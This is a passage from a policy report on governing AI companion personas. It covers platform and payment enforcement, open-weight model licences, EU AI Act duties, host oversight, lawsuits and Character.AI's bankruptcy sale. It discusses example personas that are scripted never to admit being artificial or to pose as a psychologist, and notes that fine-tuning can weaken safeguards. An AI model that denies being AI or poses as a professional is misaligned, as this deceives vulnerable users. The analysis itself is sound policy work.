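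US copyright law makes removal the safe choice for a model hub. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host that meets certain conditions isn't liable for infringing files that users upload, provided it removes them promptly after a valid notice. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host must restore the file 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant goes to court. Few hobbyists are likely to send one, because they would have to give their name and address and risk a lawsuit from a company such as Disney.

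The person who wrote Mara's character file owns the copyright in its text if the writing is original enough, and could ask a hub to remove a copy with the AI disclosure deleted. Copyright does not help against a newly written character with the same harmful traits.

Real people have less legal power than copyright holders to get a persona removed. Copyright doesn't protect a name or a personality, and the rules on using someone's likeness vary between US states. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover text-only personas. Someone whose former partner makes a chatbot based on her must often rely on the site's own rules.

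In October 2024 Drew Crecente found that a Character.AI user had made a chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The company deleted the chatbot after the family complained publicly, and said it had broken the rules on impersonation. Those rules were already in place when the user made the chatbot, but no one applied them until Crecente found it.

### How private rules compare with law

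Private enforcement can be very fast. Apple acted on Talkie after reporters approached it, whereas the FTC's inquiry into companions has had no visible result in more than a year. Apple could move faster mostly because it faced a lower standard of proof. It only had to decide that it no longer wanted to sell the app, while a prosecutor would have to show that MiniMax broke a particular law.

Private rules are also easy to apply across borders. Apple removed Talkie worldwide, while New York's act protects only users in New York. But a supplier's rules cover only its own service, so Google's customers could still download Talkie.

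Enforcement is inconsistent. The stores reached different results on Talkie in the same week, and developers can't always tell which rule they have broken. Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that Talkie had earlier disappeared from Apple's US store for unspecified "technical reasons". A statute can be just as vague, as New York's is, but a court's interpretation is public, so other developers can follow it.

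A developer's options for appeal depend heavily on the supplier. Apple lets developers appeal to its own review board. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons for removing their content. Online platforms above the small-company limits must also offer an internal complaint process, and users can take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding. A hobbyist in Lisbon could use these rights if a large model hub deleted an android persona's character file, but not if a payment processor closed the hobbyist's account.

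Supporters of private rules can point out that a solo developer may ignore a letter from a foreign regulator but will usually answer one from their payment company. A supplier can ask for a specific fix, such as a reporting button, without shutting the product down. Small sites also have little incentive to restrain themselves. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app in Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that they read the flagged content themselves, but he thought stronger age verification would drive users away. If every store and processor required the same check, he would have less reason to fear losing users to a competitor.

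One objection to these rules is that they let a few companies suppress lawful fiction without explaining themselves. In July 2025 the games site itch.io removed all its adult works from search and browsing after a campaign group, Collective Shout, complained to payment firms about games depicting rape and incest. The site acted before it could warn creators or review the works individually, so it also hid books and games that nobody had complained about. It restored free adult works to its listings about a week later.

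It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, whose Steam store had also removed games, replied that processors had cited Mastercard's rule on damage to its brand. A creator who wanted to appeal could have gone to the store, the processor, the bank or the card network, and each could have blamed another.

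A developer dropped by one of these firms usually can't bring a free speech claim against it, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private firms. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing companies into punishing speech. If a court struck down New York's ban on fictional characters who claim to be alive, the state couldn't then threaten Stripe to make it drop the developer of such a character.

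The censorship complaint is much more convincing against payment firms than against app stores. Apple refuses an explicit persona but tells its developer that "there is always the open Internet", which is true for a free site. Visa and Mastercard handle so much online spending outside China that a paid site has few practical alternatives if both refuse it. They should therefore have to give written reasons and time to comply before cutting off lawful content, except in urgent cases such as sexual images of children. This would slow enforcement somewhat, but the delay seems reasonable for material such as a written vampire romance.

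Strict private rules can also push users towards less careful services. After Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters, Dennis Colley promoted a new site, HereHaven, to those who were leaving, and told the Bureau, "You'd be stupid not to, right?" He described its core users as roughly 16 to 25. Nobody has counted how many teenagers moved to other services and how many stopped chatting with AI characters, so this doesn't show that Character.AI should have kept them. But the number of accounts a platform closes is a poor measure of how many children it has protected, because some may go elsewhere.

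### Which suppliers each developer can do without

| Case | App store | Payment firm | Model hub | Inference or server host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription app | Could move to the web, but would lose customers | Needs the stores' billing or a processor | Not needed: the founders have the weights | Needed, but easy to replace |
| Hobby website | Not needed | Not needed while the site is free | Not needed | Needed, unless the hobbyist runs everything at home |
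| Shared file | Not needed | Not needed | Helps people find the file, but other sites can carry it | Not needed |
| Local use | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed after the download | Not needed |

The subscription app is by far the most exposed. If half its 4,000 subscribers pay through Apple, removal from Apple's App Store would put about $20,000 of monthly revenue at risk. The founders could open a website and ask subscribers to move there, but they would need a payment processor willing to accept Mara, and some subscribers would never see the request.

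The hobbyist could replace a lost inference host in an evening. If every host refused the android, the hobbyist could run a smaller model on a gaming PC at home without needing a host's permission. The android would answer more slowly, and the site would go down whenever the computer did.

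## Model licences and duties on those who release the weights

The upstream developer is the only supplier involved in all four cases, including the persona run on a laptop. Since it loses control of the weights once people download them, its influence depends on the licence it chooses and the safety training it does before release.

### What current licences forbid

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model for any purpose. Their main condition is that people who pass the model on must keep the licence text and copyright notices. They have no rules on personas that pose as human, deceive users or take part in sexual role play.

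Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, required anyone distributing a model to impose Google's restrictions on the next recipient as "an enforceable provision". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes one of those restrictions, a ban on sexually explicit content that gave "sexual chatbots" as an example. In April 2026 Google switched to the Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". A developer can now build a sexually explicit Mara on Gemma 4 without breaching its licence, but doing so on a model still under the old terms would breach them.

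Meta uses both kinds of licence. Its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, is under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). The much larger Muse Spark Open came out in October 2026 under Meta's own Muse Model License. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists its main conditions: users must accept an acceptable use policy and display "Built with Muse" on their products, and companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate licence. The subscription app makes about $40,000 a month, so it could use the model for free. The label would help regulators, who often can't tell which model a companion runs on, but Lambert observes that almost no one has complied with similar requirements.

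The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers Meta's previous model family, forbids intentionally deceiving others, and one of its examples is "Representing that the use of Llama 4 or outputs are human-generated". Daniel's character file very likely breaks this rule because it tells him never to admit to being artificial. The policy also bans impersonating someone without consent, which would cover a chatbot posing as a former girlfriend. It doesn't ban an adult's romance with an invented character or mention claims to be conscious, so the android can insist that she is conscious.

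The Llama 4 licence also grants no rights in its multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU. Every Llama 4 model Meta has released is multimodal, so the hobbyist in Lisbon can't lawfully build the android on any of them, though people there may use products that others have built on them.

Model size also affects which licence rules a hobbyist has to follow. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 408 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked high-end Mac Studio computers. Muse Glimmer needs about 15 gigabytes, and the largest Gemma 4 model is about the same size. Someone who wants a recent American model for a gaming PC can therefore easily find one whose licence has no rules on use.

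### From a complaint to a lawsuit

If Daniel runs on Llama 4 and Meta wants to enforce its rule against posing as human, it first has to learn about him, probably from journalists, researchers or users. Meta has published channels for reporting a breach. It could then ask the founders to change the character file.

If the founders refused, Meta could terminate their licence, which would require them to stop using the model and delete it. But termination would change only their legal rights, and the model file on their server would still work.

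Meta could also ask a model hub or server company to act. Hubs sometimes enforce licences on their own initiative. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and that staff cited a section of the underlying model's licence. A hub can remove a model without proving in court that the licence is valid.

A lawsuit would be much harder to win. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States, since they can be seen as purely functional. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The founders might never have agreed to Meta's terms if they downloaded a fine-tuned version from a stranger who had left them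 out. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sought damages or a court order against someone for breaking its use terms, although some had suspended accounts. Developers had obvious people to sue, such as those making fake nudes with image models whose licences prohibited it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because many developers are very large companies. In October 2026, Lambert still described Meta's new licence as unproven in court and expected Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Licensors also have a reason to avoid a test case, because if they lost, every other user would learn that they could ignore the terms.

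Public authorities can sue over the misuse of open models without relying on an enforceable model licence. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the owners of websites that made fake nudes with modified open models.

Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act works through licences. It requires large AI providers to make their licensees keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed this ability. The marking duty covers images, video and audio, so it wouldn't help with a text persona. But a similar law could oblige upstream developers to act on complaints about personas posing as human, instead of leaving it to their discretion. Revoking a licence doesn't retrieve the weights,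 so such a law would work best against known businesses.

### How often licence terms get lost

A model's licence terms can reach a persona developer only if everyone who modifies and re-releases the model passes them on. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licence labels of modified models with those of the models they came from. The label had changed in about 15% of 320,065 such pairs, mostly from a restrictive licence to a more open one. When the original model was under Google's old Gemma terms, the new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. A developer who builds a companion on one of these relabelled Gemma models may not know that the original terms banned sexual chatbots.

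More terms disappear when developers put a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched public code for popular models and checked that each program loaded the model. They could compare the model's licence with the software's in 362,424 cases, and found a conflict in 35.5% of them. AI-specific licences often restrict use, but only 0.4% of the software projects using a model with one kept a licence of that type.

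The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the licences. When they used a European compatibility table that lacks rules for AI-specific licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. The higher figure may also overstate the number of breaches, because a program that only fetches a model from Hugging Face doesn't necessarily distribute it. But the study covered only public code, and developers of private companion apps may have even less reason to state their licence obligations.

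Developers often fail to meet the simple conditions of permissive licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels didn't include the full licence text. Even among applications built on models that came with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

None of these studies covered companions specifically. But most developers leave out the notice, even though copying it is free and restricts nobody. A licence term requiring Daniel to say he is AI would probably be followed no more often, because the founders could lose subscribers by complying.

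### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A language model that can write stories, answer questions and play Mara counts as general-purpose.

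Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It also requires an open licence. Under European Commission guidelines published in 2025, a licence that requires some commercial users to get separate permission doesn't qualify, so the Muse Model License probably doesn't. Gemma 4's Apache licence should qualify, provided Google also publishes the required information about the model.

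The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and developers have typically used a small fraction of that for models of this size. The models that people can most easily run at home are therefore not subject to the Act's strictest duties, which include testing the model and reducing serious risks.

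Even those duties would do little about an individual companion. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but it focuses on attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, so it doesn't cover a persona that persuades one lonely subscriber to stay for another month.

### When a fine-tune makes someone a model provider

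Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider of it under the AI Act. According to the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Suppose the hobbyist fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 dialogues to give the android a more consistent voice. If each dialogue has 500 tokens and the training goes through them three times, the model processes 3 million tokens. This takes 6 × 8 billion × 3 million, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, operations. If the upstream developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

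| Amount of compute | Operations |
|---|---|
| The hobbyist's fine-tune | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit if the original model's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² |
| One third of the original model's compute | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |

The fine-tune would need about 1.7 million times as much compute to make the hobbyist a model provider. If the upstream developer hasn't disclosed its training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. The fine-tune still uses less than 1/200,000 of that. A model generally starts to count as general-purpose at 10²³ operations. Low-rank adaptation takes somewhat less compute than this estimate assumes.

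In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) criticises this test because changes that weaken a model's safeguards need very little compute, so they fall far below the limit. The criticism is correct, but lowering the limit wouldn't necessarily help. The hobbyist would then have to write a copyright policy and summarise 2,000 invented dialogues, and neither would make the android safer. The founders of the subscription app also have duties as the provider of an AI system, however little they changed the model. The gap in duties is widest for someone who shares an adapter, because they probably don't count as the provider of either a model or a system.

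### Safety work before release

Open weights can't be recalled, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which developers assess a model's risks before release. They would release it openly only if there is credible evidence that they can control those risks, and would otherwise restrict or withhold access. The EU's code of practice also emphasises work before release, since developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards.

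Some model developers already do part of this work. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was releasing the weights. The model card, which Lambert quotes, still recommends adding safeguards suited to each product. The founders would therefore have to provide their own suicide protocol and check how Mara responds in a crisis.

Safety training can make a model follow its developer's use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers train their models partly to avoid producing content that their policies prohibit. But models' behaviour often doesn't match the policies. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even when their developers' terms forbade this. A persona like Elin, the supposed psychologist, can therefore break a policy without the model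 refusing.

Modifying an open-weight model may unintentionally weaken or remove the safeguards trained into it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened safeguards by accident and standard tests often missed the change. A developer who fine-tunes Mara on love stories should therefore test her again with messages from a user in crisis, even if the original model handled them well. Gomes adds that closed models have a similar weakness when their providers let customers fine-tune them.

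Upstream developers would bear most of the cost of safety work before release, which helps small persona developers. One organisation can train a model to refer suicidal users to help, and thousands of personas may inherit that behaviour. But the training could also make characters worse at fiction if the model starts refusing any scene with grief or violence. The tiered proposal is designed mainly for the most advanced models and for dangers such as cyberattacks and new pathogens, so a small model that plays a convincing girlfriend would presumably pass the assessment.

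A stricter version would stop developers from releasing some models openly. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would make AI less safe, because users would move to unofficial copies and foreign services that regulators can't see. He cites the smuggling of restricted AI chips and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. Restrictions would also hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries host large public cloud regions, and downloadable models let people elsewhere adapt AI without sending all their data abroad.

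The argument about access is strong. The one about safety is plausible, but we can't infer what companion users would do from cases of smuggled chips and disobedient employees. Some people would probably settle for a supervised service if it was easier to use. Either way, a ban on future releases would achieve little for personas, because existing models play characters well and people would keep their copies. It would mostly prevent small developers from getting better models, including ones with better safety training.

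### Duties on hubs

A model hub is well placed to keep licence terms and warnings from getting lost, because most people who modify a model upload the result through a form. A law could require the hub to use this form to copy the original licence automatically, flag a conflicting label and ask whether the upload is a companion persona. For a persona, the hub could display a standard statement next to the download button that the character is AI. The law could also set a deadline for dealing with complaints.

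Much of this could be automated. Jewitt, Li and colleagues built a prototype that compares licences and could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications. Many developers could therefore fix the problem without changing models. The tool can't detect a wrong licence label on the original model, and it doesn't assess whether a persona is safe.

California has adopted a limited duty of this kind. An amendment to its AI Transparency Act, due to apply from January 2027, forbids hubs from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't put the required marks in their output. Like the rest of the act, it is mainly useful for images, video and audio.

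A large hub could easily afford a better upload form, but a volunteer-run site for character files might struggle to meet a complaint deadline. Deadlines also encourage hubs to remove anything that someone complains about, and some complaints may only be objections to a story, such as one about an android who believes she is alive. The law should therefore require a hub to tell uploaders what they have supposedly done wrong and let them fix it. None of this would stop deliberate evasion, but automatic labels would help the many uploaders who forget to copy a licence.

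### Duties on inference hosts

An inference host, unlike an upstream developer or a hub, can stop a running persona. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI while people are using it, including monitoring traffic, identifying customers and enforcing limits. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. A host could, for example, check who its customers are, keep records, run a separate filter on replies and suspend accounts. The filter would keep working even if the customer's fine-tuning had weakened the model's own safeguards.

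Ansari based the ratings on evidence from four vendors. The ratings show that the technology exists, but they don't show that it works well as regulation. A second person checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five. The favourable ratings also depend on the assumptions that the company offering the service cooperates and that its users aren't highly skilled at avoiding controls. Both assumptions seem fair for the hobby website, whose developer wants to keep the android running and has no particular wish to hurt anyone.

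The main drawback is that users lose privacy. Ansari notes that checking each request intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't. If every host had to scan every message, a visitor's confession to the android would pass through a monitoring system the visitor may not know about. A filter would also have trouble distinguishing a suicidal user from someone writing a tragedy, and a host that feared penalties would probably block both.

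A duty limited to customers would be less intrusive. The host would verify who pays for the account, keep that information secure and investigate specific complaints, but it wouldn't routinely read conversations. Hobbyists could remain pseudonymous to visitors and would hardly notice the check, since the host probably already has their names from the payment details. Verification would also make it possible to contact the developer of a persona that had harmed someone. However, the host wouldn't learn of harms that nobody reports, which is a serious weakness when the users are lonely or very young.

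Strict duties on hosts would also give developers like the hobbyist a reason to run their models at home. Gomes's argument about displacement is more convincing here than for model releases, because moving a model home is easy. That is another reason to begin with customer checks and complaints, which few honest developers would go to much trouble to avoid.

### Whether to leave local use alone

The remaining proposal is to exempt people who run a persona on their own computer. California's and New York's companion laws already have roughly this effect. An explicit exemption would remove doubts about the developers of general-purpose chat programs. It would end when the user let other people talk to the persona.

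The privacy argument for an exemption is that real oversight would have to take place inside the user's home. A regulator can't check what Mara says on a disconnected laptop unless the laptop records the conversation or reports on its owner. People tell companions about their marriages, illnesses and sexual fantasies, and some choose local use because nobody else can read what they write. Monitoring their laptops would put all of them under surveillance to find a few harmful conversations.

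The free expression argument is that a private role play resembles writing a story or keeping a diary. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone just for possessing obscene material at home. The Court later allowed states to ban possession of child sexual abuse material, even at home. But a role play with a fictional android who says she is alive is much closer to the material that *Stanley* protects. It would be strange if an adult could write her lines by hand but needed the state's approval to have a computer generate them.

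The case for oversight starts from the harm a persona can do in private. A local companion may encourage a suicidal user and never mention a crisis line. The user may be a child of 14, and there is no company to notice that something is wrong. Someone could also use a local persona to rehearse abuse of a real person. Most users are drawn to local personas mainly because no outsider is involved, but for people at risk that is the main danger.

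Gomes hopes to make openness safer partly through chips that can verify what software is running on them. Such checks could in principle cover models that people run themselves. But he acknowledges unresolved problems with older machines, large-scale deployment and civil liberties. Hundreds of millions of existing computers lack these chips, and a persona doesn't need a powerful computer. Replacing them all to control fictional characters would be far out of proportion to the harm.

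The case for oversight is strongest for children and people in crisis, but a general duty on local users would do little for either group. A 14-year-old who ignores an age limit would also ignore a duty to report, and a person in crisis is unlikely to install a monitor. Makers of chat programs could help more by including a crisis message that is on by default and works without sending data anywhere, so nobody would have to read users' conversations. Adults and determined teenagers could turn it off, but it would still reach people who never change the settings.

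## Enforcing the law against a small, anonymous or foreign developer

An enforcement case usually begins when someone notices a problem with a persona. That person, or an official, then has to identify the developer, find a court with power over them, prove a breach, and collect money or shut the persona down. A case against a small developer can fail at any of these stages.

### From a complaint to a name

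Users who are fond of a persona rarely report it, so complaints are more likely to come from parents, former partners and journalists. S9051B leaves enforcement to New York's attorney general, who must run a website for complaints. California's attorney general must set up a similar channel by 1 January 2028, according to GovBuddy's copy of SB 1119. New York's RAISE Act creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but that office will oversee developers of the most powerful models.

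The subscription app is easy to trace because Apple and Google know whom they pay. The hobbyist uses a pseudonym, but the inference host has a payment card on file. An attorney general can usually demand such records before suing anyone. A private person normally has to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the host. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many US courts first require the plaintiff to try to notify the developer and to produce some evidence for the claim. A host abroad may ignore an American subpoena, and a request through its own country's courts is slow.

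The person who shared the character file may have given the model hub only a throwaway email address. When people run the model on their own computers, there is no operator to find.

### Whether a court has power over the developer

The New York State Senate's text of S9051B allows cases against people "within or outside the state" as long as the user is in New York. But the US Constitution lets a state's courts hear a case against someone outside the state only if they have enough contact with it, for example by deliberately doing business there.

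Founders who charge New Yorkers $10 a month clearly have enough contact with the state to be sued there. A hobbyist in Lisbon who runs a free site and doesn't ask where visitors live can argue that they never aimed it at New York. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court took a broad view of such contacts when it let a Californian sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over tracking software on his phone, even though Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. But Shopify allegedly knew where the phone was and profited from the data, while the hobbyist doesn't know where visitors are or profit from their data.

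A judgment against the hobbyist might also be worthless. Courts generally won't collect another government's penalties, so New York would struggle to recover a fine in Portugal, although a Portuguese court might enforce compensation for an injured user. In October 2025, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and challenged Ofcom in a US court. Portuguese authorities pose a greater risk to the hobbyist because they can enforce EU law at home.

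### Proving what a persona said

A persona's replies vary, so a screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. The subscription app's database contains every conversation, and a court can order the founders to hand over the relevant ones. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators to keep certain records for at least three years, including conversations that indicate serious self-harm by a child who died or was badly hurt because of the chats.

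If neither the hobbyist nor the host keeps logs, investigators could test the android character themselves by sending it a few hundred messages, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with six apps. Anyone can read the shared file, but the character's replies depend partly on the model and settings that each downloader chooses, so the uploader can blame those choices for a harmful reply.

| Stage | Subscription app | Hobby website | Shared file | Local use |
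|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Subscribers, parents and app stores | Visitors, if they complain | Hub users | People with access to the computer |
| Identifying | Store and payment records | The host's records, if it cooperates | Perhaps only an email address | No operator to identify |
| Jurisdiction | Clear where the app has subscribers | Doubtful for a free foreign site | More doubtful still | No operator to sue |
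| Proof | The company's database | Test conversations | The file, but not every reply it leads to | The user's own files |
| Remedy | Court orders and some money | A shutdown by the host, but little money | An end to new downloads from the hub | None |

### What a small company could owe

An injured user can recover at least $1,000 per violation of SB 243, plus legal fees. If the subscription app had no suicide protocol and 30 Californians could show that this had injured them, the founders would owe at least $30,000. AGORA's copy of the law doesn't specify what counts as one violation. If each conversation were a separate violation and each person had 50 conversations, the minimum would rise to $1.5 million.

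S9051B sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each reply as a separate violation, 20 unlawful replies could cost the founders $500,000, more than their annual revenue. New York's attorney general can also seek damages, refunds and the profits from the violation.

A New York court can also order a developer to destroy unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". If the founders trained Mara's adapter on chats unlawfully obtained from teenagers, they might have to delete both the chats and the adapter. The FTC has won similar orders, including one in 2022 against WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo over models built with children's data, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. But the founders could download a fresh copy of the original model, because the upstream developer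 trained it on other data.

A liability waiver in the terms of service wouldn't protect the founders, because S9051B makes such waivers void. If they split the business between companies to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery, a court must hold the companies jointly liable as far as the law allows.

If the app admitted 40 Californian children without the required time limits, the maximum penalty under SB 1119 would be $200,000 for negligent violations ($5,000 per child) or $600,000 for intentional ones ($15,000 per child).

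A child who suffers actual harm can also sue under SB 1119, but the law sets no minimum award. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. An earlier version expressly allowed punitive damages, but the final text doesn't mention them.

| Law | Who brings the case | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Injured users | 30 users, one violation each | At least $30,000, plus legal fees |
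| S9051B | New York's attorney general | 20 violations | Up to $500,000 |
| SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | 40 children, one negligent violation each | Up to $200,000 |
| SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | 40 children, one intentional violation each | Up to $600,000 |

Courts would rarely impose the maximum penalty on a company this small. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and California's courts consider a defendant's ability to pay. Private lawyers are reluctant to take a case when the defendant has no money, even if the law provides for legal fees. A limited company usually protects its founders' savings, although New York's definition of an operator can include a company's owners. The hobbyist, who has no company, would be personally liable.

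According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the technology industry group TechNet complained that one conversation with a child could lead to three overlapping cases. The final version of SB 1119 reduced the overlap by deleting SB 243's separate duties to minors. But both laws still require a self-harm protocol for children, so the founders could face suits under both if they had no protocol.

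### Audits and other paperwork

SB 1119 requires operators to get an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's first public release, whichever is later. They need another every two years, and before any major change that their own risk assessment links to greater danger to children. They must send a summary of each audit to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. The exemption for operators with less than $500 million in revenue ends in 2032, and the text has no relief for small companies after that.

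The exemption doesn't cover the law's other paperwork. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after, an operator that admits children must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use its safety features. The two founders would have to recruit families for these tests. From July 2027, SB 243 also requires an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many times the app referred someone to a crisis service and on its protocols for suicidal users. The founders can avoid most of the work SB 1119 requires by keeping children out, but they would still have to file the SB 243 report.

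### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

The Character.AI settlements of January 2026 covered Megan Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants were the company, its two founders and Google, and the terms weren't immediately available. Jones reports that Garcia's case ended in October. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused her son's death.

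Judge Conway had earlier allowed Garcia to pursue Google on the theory that it supplied a component of a defective product. A family that couldn't collect from a hobbyist might try the same argument against the upstream developer. That case would be harder, because Google had much closer ties to Character.AI than an upstream developer has to a stranger who downloads its weights. Both of Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

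The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a subscriber who was heartbroken over Mara but had no such injury would have no claim. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective when the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

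Small companies are not exempt. If the founders build free components into a paid app, they are liable for defects in those components too.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The hobby website therefore has a good defence if its code is open. It probably has one even if the code is closed, because the directive generally applies to products supplied commercially. The hobbyist could lose this protection by using visitors' personal data as payment, for example by selling it. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away model weights.

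The developer has a separate defence for the character file. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A two-page character description is much like an e-book, but an adapter is closer to software.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy did to claims and chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character Technologies' chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. The company owed more than $50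 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. Injured users must then file claims in the bankruptcy, and they are usually paid after lenders who have security over the company's assets. Governments can continue cases to stop unlawful conduct, but they must collect any penalties through the bankruptcy.

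Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They later objected to the proposed bidding rules, but the judge decided to overrule their objections, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026).

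Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as its opening bidder on 14 November, one day after the bidder was formed. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. It also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

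A coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general opposed the deal. They said the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The company had told users in that policy that it didn't sell personal information for money.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that the company valued at more than $32 million. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. The combined $44.7 million in cash is less than the debts at filing, even before bankruptcy costs, so some creditors may not be repaid in full.

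The company now says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer will receive adults' chats so that those users can keep using their characters, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors' accounts is an improvement, but it may not protect a 19-year-old whose account contains conversations from when they were 16. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors. The buyer will also get the company's AI models, and Jones argues that deleting children's chats wouldn't necessarily remove what the models learned from them. From July 2027, SB 1119 will forbid operators from selling a child's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot, but it has no such ban for adults' information.

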